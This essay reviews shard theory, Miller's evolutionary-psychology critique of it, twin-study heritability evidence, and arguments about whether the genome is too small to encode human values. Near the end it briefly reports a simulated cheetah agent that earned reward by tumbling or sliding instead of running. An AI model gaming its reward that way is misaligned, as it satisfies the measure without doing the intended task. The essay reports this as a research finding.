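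Turner made his largest revision on 21 October 2024, when he raised the figure to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, a method for training neural networks that he had helped to develop. Ordinary training adjusts weights throughout a network in response to each example. With gradient routing, the designer decides which part of the network learns from which data, so a skill or piece of knowledge tends to end up in a chosen region. Turner says it is unclear whether the genome can direct learning to particular areas of the cortex in this way, but he now thinks it possible.

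This revision is important because gradient routing challenges the first step of his argument. If learning can be steered to a region, the genome could use that region as an address for a concept that hasn't been learned yet. The address would be coarse, because a circuit attached to a whole patch of cortex would respond to everything the patch represents. It might distinguish thoughts about people from thoughts about food, but probably not thoughts about death from thoughts about sleep. Still, his own tenfold increase is a good reason not to treat information inaccessibility as established.

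The claim is also hard to test by watching what animals do. In an exchange with Miller, Turner imagined frogs that learn to recognise a dangerous undercurrent. If the current has no sign that an innate circuit could detect, evolution may be unable to give the frogs an aversion to that current alone, even though every adult frog has a concept of it. A biologist would not notice the missing aversion because the frogs would be well adapted to hundreds of other dangers. Turner concluded that we probably could not tell whether genes can reach abstract concepts by looking at how well animals are adapted to their surroundings. Miller regards how well animals are adapted as evidence that the details of brain development place little limit on what evolution can do.

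### From a first sip of juice to an adult preference

Turner's view requires an explanation of how people come to care about things that genes cannot point to. He and Pope start from three assumptions. The first is that most of the cortex begins with random local connections. The second is that the brain learns to predict its next sensory input, which is called self-supervised learning because the input itself shows whether the prediction was right. The third is that the brain also learns by reinforcement, from innate reward circuits that respond to simple events such as sugar on the tongue.

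Pope and Turner illustrate the theory with a baby and a pouch of juice. At first the baby has no concept of juice. It waves its arms, grabs the pouch more or less by accident, and gets some juice in its mouth. The sugar triggers an innate reward circuit. The brain then has to work out which of its recent computations to strengthen, a step known as credit assignment.

David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), suggests how crude this step could be, using a lollipop in place of the juice. The circuit might strengthen everything that had been active in the last 30 seconds but not just before. That would include random twitches as well as useful computations, such as reaching towards a bright red disc in the middle of the visual field. But reaching towards the disc leads to sugar again later, while the twitches mostly don't. After enough repetitions, the baby reliably reaches for lollipops,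 and the twitches have faded or survive as small habits.

The baby has acquired a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts because of past rewards. At first, the juice shard just makes the baby reach when a pouch is in view. Then the baby turns round to find a pouch behind it, gets the juice, and the shard comes to cover that situation too. Crying may bring an adult with the juice, so crying can become part of the same routine.

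Meanwhile, the baby is building a world model by learning to predict its surroundings. The model comes to represent juice as something that continues to exist out of sight and is usually in the kitchen. The shard can use this concept because both are learned parts of the same brain. A toddler who wants juice can now look for it in the kitchen. Years later, an adult can put juice on a shopping list when there is none in the house. When the adult considers several plans, the juice shard adds weight to those that the world model predicts will lead to juice, and may count against those that will not. Pope and Turner call this bidding. Other shards also bid, perhaps one for saving money and one for looking after the adult's teeth.

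The innate circuit has not changed since the first day. It detects sugar and contains no concept of juice, kitchens or shopping. Experience has connected the concept of juice to the adult's decisions, so the genes never had to specify where the concept would form.

The same process could produce values that no gene specifies. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* gives a social example. A friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. In time, the person develops a friendship shard that is active when the friend is nearby and favours spending time together. Genes could build a detector for smiles but not one for friendship, which on this account nobody needs.

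Fear of death can arise without reward or punishment for thinking about death. Pope points out that he would hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal, although evolution cannot have prepared him for it. He can imagine what it would be like and see that it would harm nearly everything he cares about. Death is bad in the same way for anyone who has plans or loves other people. Pope also observes that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and that a dead person is not just asleep or far away. If people had an innate aversion to death, he would expect children to show it as soon as they understood the concept. This evidence is suggestive but informal, and an innate fear could also develop late.

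Udell uses shard theory to explain why people sometimes protect their values from reward. Most people know that heroin would strongly activate their reward circuits, yet they avoid it, which would be puzzling if their goal were reward itself. On shard theory, people can foresee that heroin would create a powerful new shard, and that their family, work and other interests would suffer once that shard took over. Their present shards therefore steer them away from the drug. Udell gives the similar case of a student who turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more selfish there.

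Udell suggests that moral philosophy might begin in much the same way. Different shards are active in different situations, and a person may look for one rule that fits them all. The rule's consequences in unfamiliar situations are then largely accidental, which would explain why philosophers keep finding cases where an attractive moral theory conflicts with strong intuitions. Udell gives no evidence that people reconcile their shards this way.

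### What the theory adds to Byrnes's account

A commenter on Miller's critique called shard theory mostly a catchy name for Byrnes's picture of the brain. Turner accepted much of this, saying the theory had inherited an enormous amount from Byrnes and that he knew of no disagreement between them about neuroscience.

The two accounts differ mainly in their treatment of what happens after people acquire their desires. Byrnes concentrates on the innate circuits and how they train the rest of the brain, while Pope and Turner focus more on how learned values compete, bargain and change one another. Pope and Turner also try to explain how something a person first wants as a means becomes an end in itself, how people form a picture of themselves, and where biases come from. They expect their theory to apply to any system that learns in roughly this way, including artificial neural networks.

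Shard theorists do not all mean the same thing by "shard". Turner rejects the idea that shards are like little people, which the talk of bidding and bargaining suggests, and thinks most pursue goals only in the limited sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does. In Udell's version, large shards in adults can be clever enough to scheme against one another. The explanation of moral reflection seems to need shards of this cleverer kind.

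One reader thought the bidding resembled an account of the lamprey, a primitive fish, in Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*. Regions of the lamprey's pallium, the structure from which the cortex evolved, each promote one action, such as fleeing a predator or building a nest. The striatum selects the strongest bid and blocks the others. This supports the idea that brains choose between competing influences, but not the claim that reward created those influences during the animal's lifetime. Someone who believed in innate drives would also expect to find a region dedicated to fleeing predators.

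Turner rejects the idea that genes determine a large part of human values in a complicated way, so that those values are themselves adaptations. He does accept some evolved influence, and agreed with a commenter who summarised Turner's view as a general learning algorithm with a number of evolved nudges, for example towards friendship or away from disgusting things. This directly contradicts the evolved-values premise, though how much of the premise it contradicts depends on how many nudges there are and how specific they can be.

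### The theory since 2022

Udell doubted the theory from the beginning, writing in his overview that it was "probably not going to pan out", although he thought its competitors had little support either. The theory's most troubling difficulty, in his view, was explaining why people get better at learning from their mistakes. An older person can realise years later that a decision was wrong, and change, without any new punishment. If a crude innate circuit determines which computations to strengthen, it is unclear why wisdom should make any difference.

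Pope restated the theory in June 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He stressed that he was not proposing a blank slate, and his starting guess for any behavioural trait is that genes and environment each account for about half of the influence on it. He thinks genes act mostly by adjusting the learning process. For example, they can make sugar more rewarding for one person than for another, which makes the first person more likely to grow up fond of ice cream, but they do not build the circuit that makes someone see ice cream and want it.

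Pope also named influences that belong to neither the reward circuits nor the learning of predictions. For example, infants innately pay attention to faces. The distance between brain areas and the amount of noise in the neurons also affect which computations are easy to learn.

Filan also asked about religion. He assumed that genes influence how often people pray, but could not see how a reward for sugar or smiles would lead to that. Pope suggested that innate circuits might estimate how much awe a person is feeling, and that people whose circuits reward awe more strongly might be drawn to religion. Filan objected that if people learn awe, it should be in different places in different brains. Pope answered that the circuits would not need a fixed location, because they could use patterns that tend to accompany the emotion. He called these possible links from innate circuits to the world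 model "learned pointers."

This brings Pope close to some of the theory's critics. Turner's strict claim still holds, since a circuit that responds to rough correlates of awe does not fire exactly when a person feels awe. But a circuit rarely has to be exact for evolution to favour it. If rough correlates are good enough to make some people more religious than others, they may be good enough to make most people care about their children or resent being cheated. In that case, there is much less practical difference between hard-coding a value and nudging people towards it.

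Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, was harsher in reviews on LessWrong. He thought most of what was true in shard theory had appeared in earlier research, especially work that describes the brain as a machine for prediction, and that the new vocabulary made this research harder to find. He singled out the claim that values are inaccessible to the genome as new but confused. In his view, circuits for regulating the body evolved long before the cortex, and evolution then connected the cortex to them. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these older circuits and that the genome might have more access than he had supposed. He asked what evidence showed that this access extended to abstract concepts. Kulveit's review had offered little beyond the example that imagining an armed stranger produces bodily fear, which shows that thoughts can set off old circuits but not whether the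 connection is innate or learned.

Turner has since said that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake, because it does not yet make precise predictions. It does make informal ones, and his group has looked for them in artificial networks. One network was trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. Shard theory predicts separate influences, one towards the cheese and another towards the corner, with the balance depending on the situation. The researchers found parts of the network that they could manipulate separately to change where it went. This fits the theory, but a small network in a maze is very different from a person, and the result does not show whether the genome can point at learned concepts.

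By 2026 shard theory served mainly as a source of ideas for experiments on AI. MATS's *Team Shard*, a page about a research group that Turner helps to lead, says the theory contributed to the discovery of steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a network's internal activity to change its behaviour. It also says the theory still needs a firmer mathematical basis. Under one proposed definition, a shard is a group of similar changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's weights. Its author admitted choosing this definition somewhat arbitrarily, to have something to turn into code.

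Writers on the forums still refer to the theory, though less often than before. Most essays that link to Udell's overview date from 2022 and 2023, with a few from 2025 and one from March 2026. Nobody has yet traced a human value from a first reward to an adult preference in the way the juice example describes.

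## The evolutionary psychologists' reply and what heritability shows

Turner's claim that genes cannot point at learned concepts fits badly with how evolutionary psychologists study the mind. They explain jealousy, disgust and the love of kin as evolved responses to problems our ancestors faced repeatedly, and rarely ask how genes could specify the right neurons. In an October 2022 critique, Geoffrey Miller called shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" theory, meaning one that allows for a few innate rewards, such as the taste of sugar, and attributes nearly everything else to learning and culture. He objected to its account of how genes build things and argued that it conflicts with decades of research on why people's values differ.

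### How genes build a spine

Miller reads Turner and Pope as requiring the genome to scan a finished brain, find the concept of death and attach fear to it. He points out that genomes do nothing like this for any organ. A mutation slightly changes how a body develops, and if the changed body works better than its rivals in the usual environment, the mutation spreads. Nothing copies the design of an adult spine back into the genes, yet people reliably grow spines. Miller argues that if the lack of such copying prevented genes from building a fear of death, it would also prevent them from building hearts, retinas and antibodies.

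He adds that the path from genes to any adult organ is usually too complex for people to trace. Thousands of genes and regulatory elements interact to make a single finger. He therefore gives little weight to the fact that nobody can picture how a genome would code for an abstract fear of death. He calls reasoning from that fact an "argument from failure of imagination", a term he borrows from Richard Dawkins.

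Miller also credits Cosmides and Tooby with the point that a genome can leave out whatever a developing brain is sure to find in the world. Every child will meet solid objects that fall when dropped, so genes need not specify everything about space, time and causality, as long as they build a brain that will pick up the rest. Miller thinks the same holds for many regularities of social and sexual life, but he is reluctant to call the process learning. He says lungs grow properly only in air with the right gases at the right pressures, yet it would be peculiar to say that they learn their structure from the air.

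Byrnes explains intuitive physics in nearly the same way, so part of this disagreement is about the word "learned". Miller worries that once people call a trait learned, they stop asking what it is for. He thinks this happened with jealousy, where people who assumed it was learned overlooked how sexual jealousy differs from jealousy over resources or affection, and how jealousy differs between the sexes. He would first ask what problem a behaviour solved for our ancestors and only later how the brain produces it, as biologists do with other animals. Some jumping spiders have extra eyes that face backwards and detect predators. Miller thinks those eyes already embody a fear of death, whether or not the spider understands death.

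The spider example doesn't contradict Turner, since his claim is only about circuits that detect learned concepts. The spine is a poor comparison too, because it forms in a predictable place in every embryo. One commenter said that Miller had answered a claim about development with a claim about evolution. Selection can favour people who avoid dying, but that doesn't explain how their brains come to do it. Babies blink from birth, so genes probably lay out the blink circuit directly. But babies don't fear death in the abstract, so the later development of that fear must involve a good deal of experience.

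Miller's argument still limits what follows from Turner's. Even if genes cannot wire a circuit to the concept of death, selection could preserve any mixture of reflexes, rewards and learning biases that reliably left adults afraid of dying. Turner made a similar point in the comments. He thinks that evolution cannot select for an abstract mental property on its own, but that it did select genes that tend to produce minds that care more about their own group. He thought he and Miller agreed on most points.

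### What the twin studies found

Miller's other objection is empirical. Behaviour geneticists have found, he writes, that every human value which differs between people and can be measured reliably is heritable to some degree. He puts political values at about 40 per cent and also lists religiosity, moral intuitions, vegetarianism, food and mate preferences, parenting and attitudes to investment. Heritability is a ratio of variances, where variance is a measure of how widely people differ:

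$$h^2 = \frac{\text{variance associated with genetic differences}}{\text{total variance in the trait}}$$

Most estimates come from twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. The standard model divides the variance in a trait into a genetic part $A$, a part $C$ from the environment that twins share by growing up together, and a remainder that includes luck and errors of measurement. If $r_{MZ}$ is the correlation between identical twins and $r_{DZ}$ the correlation between fraternal twins, then

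$$r_{MZ} = A + C, \qquad r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

and therefore

$$A = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad C = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}$$

Miller relies most on *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015), which pooled virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012. It covers 17,804 traits from 2,748 publications, with an average reported heritability of 0.49, as Miller says. The total of more than 14 million twin pairs counts the same twins again for each trait, and without the repeats there are about 2.2 million. Polderman and colleagues found no trait with an average heritability of zero. Few of the twins came from poor countries, with Africa supplying 0.2 per cent of the studies and South America 0.5 per cent.

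Miller also says that the shared environment typically had negligible effects. The average reported figure was 0.17, which is not negligible, but there is good reason to think it is too high. When identical twins are more than twice as alike as fraternal twins, the formula gives a negative $C$, so researchers switch to a model without $C$ and the meta-analysis records a zero. Chance results below zero then never cancel out those above it, which pushes the average up. Applying the formula directly to the average correlations gives 0.60 for heritability and only 0.04 for the shared environment.

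Miller's summary is therefore fair for traits in general, but values do not follow that pattern. The table shows the same formula applied to some of the groups of traits in the meta-analysis.

| Traits | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
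| Cognitive | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Social values were among the least heritable of the 28 groups, and studies estimated the effect of the shared environment on them at 0.27 on average. Polderman and colleagues also name religion and spirituality as an area where the shared environment seems to matter. These results rest on little data, with only 45 correlations for fraternal twins. The heritability estimate of 0.16 has a standard error of roughly 0.14, so the true figure could be close to zero or above 0.4.

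Some of the conflict disappears when the values are considered separately. Byrnes's essay *Heritability* cites a 2012 review by Hatemi and McDermott, who found that upbringing strongly affects which political party people identify with but not how liberal or conservative they are. Eaves and colleagues found in 1990 that upbringing also strongly affects which religion people belong to. Byrnes suggests that people adopt a group from their childhood surroundings, often for life, and then find a place within it that suits them. Miller's list consists mostly of traits like conservatism and religiosity, which genes seem to influence more than they influence membership in a party or religion.

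The twin model may also understate the heritability of values. It assumes that couples do not resemble each other genetically, but people tend to marry partners who share their politics and religion. Their fraternal twins will then share more than half of the relevant variants, and the formula will count the extra similarity as an effect of the home. Other errors could inflate the estimate. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* explains that the model assumes identical and fraternal twins share their environments equally. If people treat identical twins more alike just because they are identical, the formula will count the effect as genetic.

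Researchers have tested this assumption on twins whose parents were mistaken about whether they were identical, and the results generally support it. Eric Turkheimer, a leading behaviour geneticist, therefore accepts that identical twins are unusually alike, but he sees no point in arguing over the second decimal place of heritability estimates. Other comparisons suggest that even the first decimal place is unreliable. *The genetics of neuroticism* reports that the personality meta-analysis Miller cites for a heritability of about 40 per cent combined estimates of 47 per cent from twin studies and 22 per cent from family and adoption studies. Vukasović and Bratko, who conducted the meta-analysis, attribute the gap to genes whose effects depend on one another, since identical twins share every combination of genes and more distant relatives share very few.

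Newer studies of disease show how much heritability estimates depend on the method and the population. *Alzheimer disease is (sometimes) highly heritable* (2025) reports that two ways of analysing the same twin data gave heritabilities of 59 and 71 per cent. *Mapping the heritability of disease* (2026), which covers the whole Danish population, reports an average of 44.5 per cent from twins, compared with 59.3 per cent in the 2015 meta-analysis. Neither study measured human values, but research on values uses the same methods and usually has less data.

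### Age, genomes and the cortex

Miller argues that if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. He reports that the heritability of intelligence instead rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and that the heritability of helpful behaviour rises between the ages of two and seven. This pattern is much less general than his heading suggests. The personality research he cites found that heritability decreases slightly with age. Across all traits, Polderman and colleagues found that both identical and fraternal twins become less alike after adolescence, and that estimates of heritability also fall.

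Genome-wide association studies provide a separate check. Researchers search very large samples for small genetic differences that correlate with a trait, and can then add up the effects of many variants to give each person a polygenic score. When a commenter asked for such studies of political, religious and moral values, Miller agreed that there were no very good ones yet.

The results for other behaviour are weaker than the twin studies would suggest. Byrnes quotes figures from Turkheimer's recent book, in which polygenic scores explained 13 per cent of the variance in education among unrelated people, but only 3 per cent after researchers controlled for the parents' DNA. For height, the figure fell only from 34 to 28 per cent. Parents' genes affect the home they provide, so a score can partly reflect upbringing, and this evidently matters far more for education than for height. For personality,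 the scores consistently explained less than 5 per cent of the variance. Byrnes still trusts the twin studies, and thinks the personality scores do badly mainly because they miss the effects of combinations of genes.

Miller expected that AI systems would soon be able to partly predict a person's values from their genome, and could use the prediction to serve that person better. Scores this weak would not help much with that. One reader suggested that a few megabytes of a person's social media posts might reveal more, because the posts reflect both genes and experience.

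Miller's last piece of evidence is brain imaging showing that genetic differences between people affect the connections among 39 regions of the cortex and where nerve fibres throughout the cortex acquire myelin, an insulating sheath. He thinks this directly contradicts the assumption that most cortical circuits start out random. Turner answered that genes can influence which areas acquire myelin without building a circuit that recognises dogs. Pope added that circuits that start out random can still differ with people's genes, just as engineers can draw a network's first weights from different random distributions. The imaging studies show that genetic influence extends well beyond the brainstem, but not that the cortex contains innate knowledge.

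### Fingers, algebra and red hair

All this evidence concerns differences between people, but genes can determine a trait completely without causing any differences in it. Genes give almost everybody ten fingers. If 100 people in a town of 10,000 had lost a finger in accidents and four had been born with an extra one because of a genetic variant, accidents would account for nearly all the variation in finger number, and the heritability would be about 4 per cent. Byrnes makes the same point about the number of arms.

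Mathematical ability is the opposite case. When a reader objected that twin studies show genes hard-coding part of the variation in people's biases, Turner replied that mathematical skill is heritable too. He infers that this skill is probably not hard-coded, because our ancestors were under no evolutionary pressure to do algebra and genes would have had trouble locating the concepts involved. He suggests that genes might instead alter how well learning works in the brain areas that end up handling mathematics, or how the neurons there first connect. A small advantage of this kind would show up in a twin study as heritable mathematical ability, even though every child had to learn all the mathematics.

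A 2012 twin study from Miller's own research is an even clearer example. He and his colleagues found that talking and texting on mobile phones are heritable, but natural selection cannot have built a drive to text. Divorce is also heritable, presumably because genes affect personality and looks. Genes can even affect outcomes through other people's prejudices. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that starves and bullies red-haired children, who then do badly on intelligence tests. Genes for red hair would be correlated with low scores there, although they don't directly affect the brain.

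Turkheimer (2024), in *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable*, accordingly warns against taking "heritable" to mean that genes somehow program a behaviour. He gave the name "first law of behaviour genetics" to the finding that all human behavioural traits are heritable. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* traces the finding itself back to Loehlin and Nichols, who remarked in 1976 on the "curious uniformity" of the differences between identical and fraternal twins from one trait to the next. This uniformity weakens Miller's inference, because if religiosity, divorce and texting are all moderately heritable, moderate heritability cannot help identify the values that selection built.

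Heritability is also a poor guide to how far a trait can change. Height is highly heritable, yet the average height of Japanese people rose by three to four inches in about thirty years, as the biology blog Why Evolution Is True notes in *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation in our genes* (2021). Values can shift even faster. Byrnes mentions attitudes towards gay people, and the American mothers who mostly gave up breastfeeding within a single generation in the mid-twentieth century. Twin studies could easily miss such changes because they usually compare people within one culture at one time, and whatever affects everyone in the sample equally adds nothing to the variance. Miller includes the culture that children grow up in as part of the shared environment, but $C$ can be small even if culture strongly influences everybody.

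Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, go further and argue that measures of heritability have almost no value, because everyone already knows that genes influence the development of all traits. That is too dismissive. Twin studies are evidence against a view that was reasonable before they were done, namely that genes affect everyone's capacity for religion while upbringing accounts for who becomes devout. They do not, however, explain how genes make the difference.

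### How genes could vary what people learn to value

Pope, Turner and Byrnes all accept that values are heritable, and their theories allow genetic differences to affect values in several ways. The simplest is through differences in rewards, as in Pope's example of sugar and ice cream. He sees no reason why innate reward circuitry should be the same in everyone. Breeders domesticated foxes by selecting among animals that already differed, which he takes as evidence that the foxes' reward circuits varied. Genetic differences could also affect how people learn, for example by making some people more curious.

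This would also explain why heritability might rise with age. Byrnes imagines Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. As a child she has never heard such ideas, so she is not authoritarian. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, so she has probably come across these ideas, and they appeal to her. Her identical twin would tend to end up with similar views even if the two were raised apart. Byrnes admits he does not know what kind of reward could have this effect on someone's politics. Pope compares the process to training an AI by reinforcement. At first the system acts at random and the reward its designers chose has no visible effect on its behaviour, but the effect grows with training.

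Miller had also asked how a theory of simple innate rewards could account for heritable traits that appear late, such as sexual jealousy or the way people treat their own children. Byrnes replied that the rewards change as the body matures. Sex drive, for example, rises at puberty without being learned. The brain's reward system also operates throughout life, so shard theory allows for genetic influence after birth.

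These replies show that heritable values are compatible with learned values, but they came after the evidence and would fit almost any result. Pope said that shard theory does not strongly predict any particular level of heritability, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Miller had argued that the theory was falsifiable and that behaviour genetics had falsified it. If Pope is right, twin studies hardly test the theory, so Miller's objection does not undermine it, but the studies also give it little support.

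### Shared drives and individual differences

The twin evidence does rule out a cruder view, in which everyone starts with the same rewards and parents then instil values. If that were right, identical twins would be no more alike in their religiosity than fraternal twins, and adoptive siblings would resemble each other as adults because they grew up in the same home. But sharing a home has little effect on how alike adoptive siblings are in most adult personality traits. Anyone who explains values by learning therefore has to accept that genes influence what people learn, and that children partly choose what they take from those around them.

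The evolved-values premise, though, is mainly about what people have in common. If selection had built a drive into everyone in exactly the same form, the drive would contribute nothing to the differences between people, and its heritability would be zero. Twin studies do detect drives that vary in strength, but only through their effects on whatever the researchers measured. A brain with five innate drives and a brain with five hundred could produce the same correlations between twins. Counting the drives requires other kinds of evidence, such as what newborns respond to before they have had much chance to learn, or circuits like the ones Dulac's laboratory found in the mouse hypothalamus.

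## Whether the genome is too small to contain human values

The size of the genome also limits how many innate drives it can encode. An adult brain seems to contain far more information than DNA can carry, and Cannell and Pope have both argued from this gap that most of what is in an adult's head must be learned. The arithmetic is simple enough to do in full, but people who accept it have drawn nearly opposite conclusions.

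### Base pairs and synapses

The human genome is about 3.1 billion base pairs long. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence comes to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. (People inherit one copy from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little.)

Much of this sequence probably does nothing that depends on its exact letters. Biologists estimate how much of it matters by comparing species. Where a mutation would do harm, selection tends to remove it, so related species keep the same letters for tens of millions of years, while useless stretches accumulate differences. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) estimates that selection preserves 8.2 per cent of the genome. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports that a later comparison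 of 240 mammals found at least 11.6 per cent, or 332 million bases, which is 83 megabytes at two bits per base. Genes in the narrow sense, the stretches that code for proteins, make up barely 2 per cent of the genome.

Nobody knows how much of the 83 megabytes concerns the brain, since the same DNA also has to build livers and immune systems. Two bits per base is also a generous estimate. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) point out in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that different sequences can often do the same job, which lowers the information in each base. They add that stretches without detectable selection might still hold a good deal of information in total, with very little in each base. So 83 megabytes is a rough figure that could be too high or too low.

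The brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between them. A complete wiring list would name the target of every synapse. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, because

$$\log_2(8.6 \times 10^{10}) \approx 36$$

and the whole list therefore needs

$$10^{14} \times 36 = 3.6 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

That is 450 terabytes, over 500,000 times the capacity of the genome and more than five million times that of the conserved part. Even if every neuron connected only to cells among its 10,000 nearest neighbours, so that each target took about 13 bits, the list would still be some 200,000 times the capacity of the genome.

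Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, does nearly the same calculation in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He assumes $10^{11}$ neurons and 37 bits per synapse, which gives $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, compared with about one gigabyte for the genome. He concludes that the genome is at least a million times too small. His own figures give a factor of roughly half a million, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

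Cannell gave similar numbers in a 2022 reply to Miller. He put the cortex and cerebellum at about $10^{15}$ bits and the genome at about $10^9$, of which only a tiny fraction could code for brain wiring. But his larger number measures how much the synapses could store, whether or not they hold anything useful.

The two men draw different conclusions. Cannell called it "simply a physical fact" that most cognitive complexity is learned. In his 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, he had already predicted that the innate contribution would be extremely small, measured in bits, compared with what a brain learns. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and that the genome must therefore contain compressed rules for wiring the brain. Spiders, for example, are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and tunnel complexity,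 and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head out to sea.

Zador also explains why selection would favour such behaviour. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, and a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive the month. Selection favours learning when it leads to better adult performance, as it might for an animal that is born looking for trees but has to discover where the local fruit grows. Humans learn for longer than perhaps any other animal, so his examples from mice and spiders may not be a good guide to the balance between innate and learned behaviour in people.

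### What a short program can build

The count does rule out a human genome that lists every synapse, though a very small animal's genome could hold such a list. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a table of every possible connection between its neurons would need about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. Miller replied to Cannell that nobody claims the human genome lists every synapse, just as nobody claims that genes fix the position of every cell in the heart.

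Pope drew a stronger conclusion in his own exchange with Miller. He wrote that the genome holds only about three billion base pairs, so most of the brain must be learned from scratch. Someone replied that this looked invalid, because a program a few gigabytes long can produce far more than a few gigabytes of meaningful data, as long as the data's Kolmogorov complexity does not exceed the program's length. The reply appears to be Turner's, since Miller addressed his answer to Pope and Turner together. If so, Turner was correcting his own co-author, which fits his view that the genome is limited by the difficulty of finding learned concepts rather than by a lack of space.

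The objection is correct. It can be written as an inequality:

$$K(\text{innate structure}) \le \text{length}(\text{genome}) + K(\text{the machinery that reads it}) + \text{constant}$$

The limit applies to the shortest description of what the genes build, however many connections that structure has. Zador's simplest example is the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. On a square sheet with 300,000 neurons along each side, this rule would wire up 90 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Listing each connection would take about 1.6 terabytes. Zador concedes that such a nervous system "would probably not be very interesting". Shuvaev and colleagues show that a slightly longer rule, under which neurons connect only to neighbours of the opposite colour, gives a more intricate pattern. Growing neurons can follow rules somewhat like this one, because molecules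 on the surfaces of cells help their fibres find the right targets.

Another of Zador's short rules is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This rule also fits on one line, but following it requires a search that takes an enormous amount of computation. A small genome is therefore compatible with either a brain that grows its circuits by rule or one that learns nearly everything.

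Chance also makes a long description of the brain weaker evidence of learning. Suppose that each neuron connects to a random tenth of its neighbours. The rule is short, but an exact record of the resulting wiring would be immensely long because it would have to include the outcome of every random choice, even though none of the wiring was learned. If an adult brain takes far more information to describe than the genome contains, the excess may come from experience, accidents of growth, or both.

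A narrower version of Cannell's argument still holds. Random wiring does not by itself supply knowledge of the world, so if everything useful in an adult's brain would take more than 775 megabytes to describe, even after the best possible compression, experience must have supplied the rest. A whole mind, with its vocabulary and its memories of faces and places, plausibly needs more than that, though nobody has measured the useful information in a brain. It is much less obvious that values do, since they are only part of what a mind contains.

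Some biologists dislike any comparison of the genome to a program. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes how cells switch genes on and off in response to their surroundings, so that the same DNA has different effects in different places. The egg, the womb and the outside world therefore supply information too, as Miller argued when he compared brain development to the growth of lungs. The DNA itself still cannot hold more than 775 megabytes.

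### Growing a network from a smaller one

A rule that repeats the same small circuit across a grid can produce a large brain, but it doesn't give that brain specific abilities, such as a spider's ability to build a web. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador and the physicist Alexei Koulakov, wanted to find out whether a short description could give an artificial network a specific skill before any training.

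They used two networks. The larger one stands for the brain and performs the task. The smaller one stands for the genome and only generates the larger one's weights. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of 0s and 1s, ten digits long in the simplest experiment. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates all of the large network's weights, so the researchers need to store only the small network's parameters.

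Training alternates between the two networks. The large network starts with random weights and trains briefly on the task. The small network then learns to reproduce the resulting weights, but only approximately, because it has far fewer parameters. The next large network starts from this imperfect copy and also trains briefly. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers repeated this cycle 500 times, then tested a large network immediately after the small one had generated it.

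| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights in the digit network, its score before training fell to that level. The skill therefore depended on which neurons the small network had connected, not just on the mixture of strong and weak connections. The method also worked on the video game BeamRider, where the large network, with 3.3 million parameters, played almost perfectly from its first games after roughly 3,500-fold compression.

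Compression sometimes improved the behaviour too. In one experiment, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as it could. After ordinary training it often tumbled on its head or slid on its back, which earned as much reward as running. The compressed version, only 4.9 times smaller, ran normally from the start and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. Zador had suggested in 2019 that a small genome might be an advantage because it leaves room only for rules that work in general. A longer genome seems biologically possible, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times as long as ours.

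The advantage was not consistent, however. A network that started with compressed knowledge of digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one with random weights. On the photographs, compression improved the network's initial performance but did not make it learn faster afterwards.

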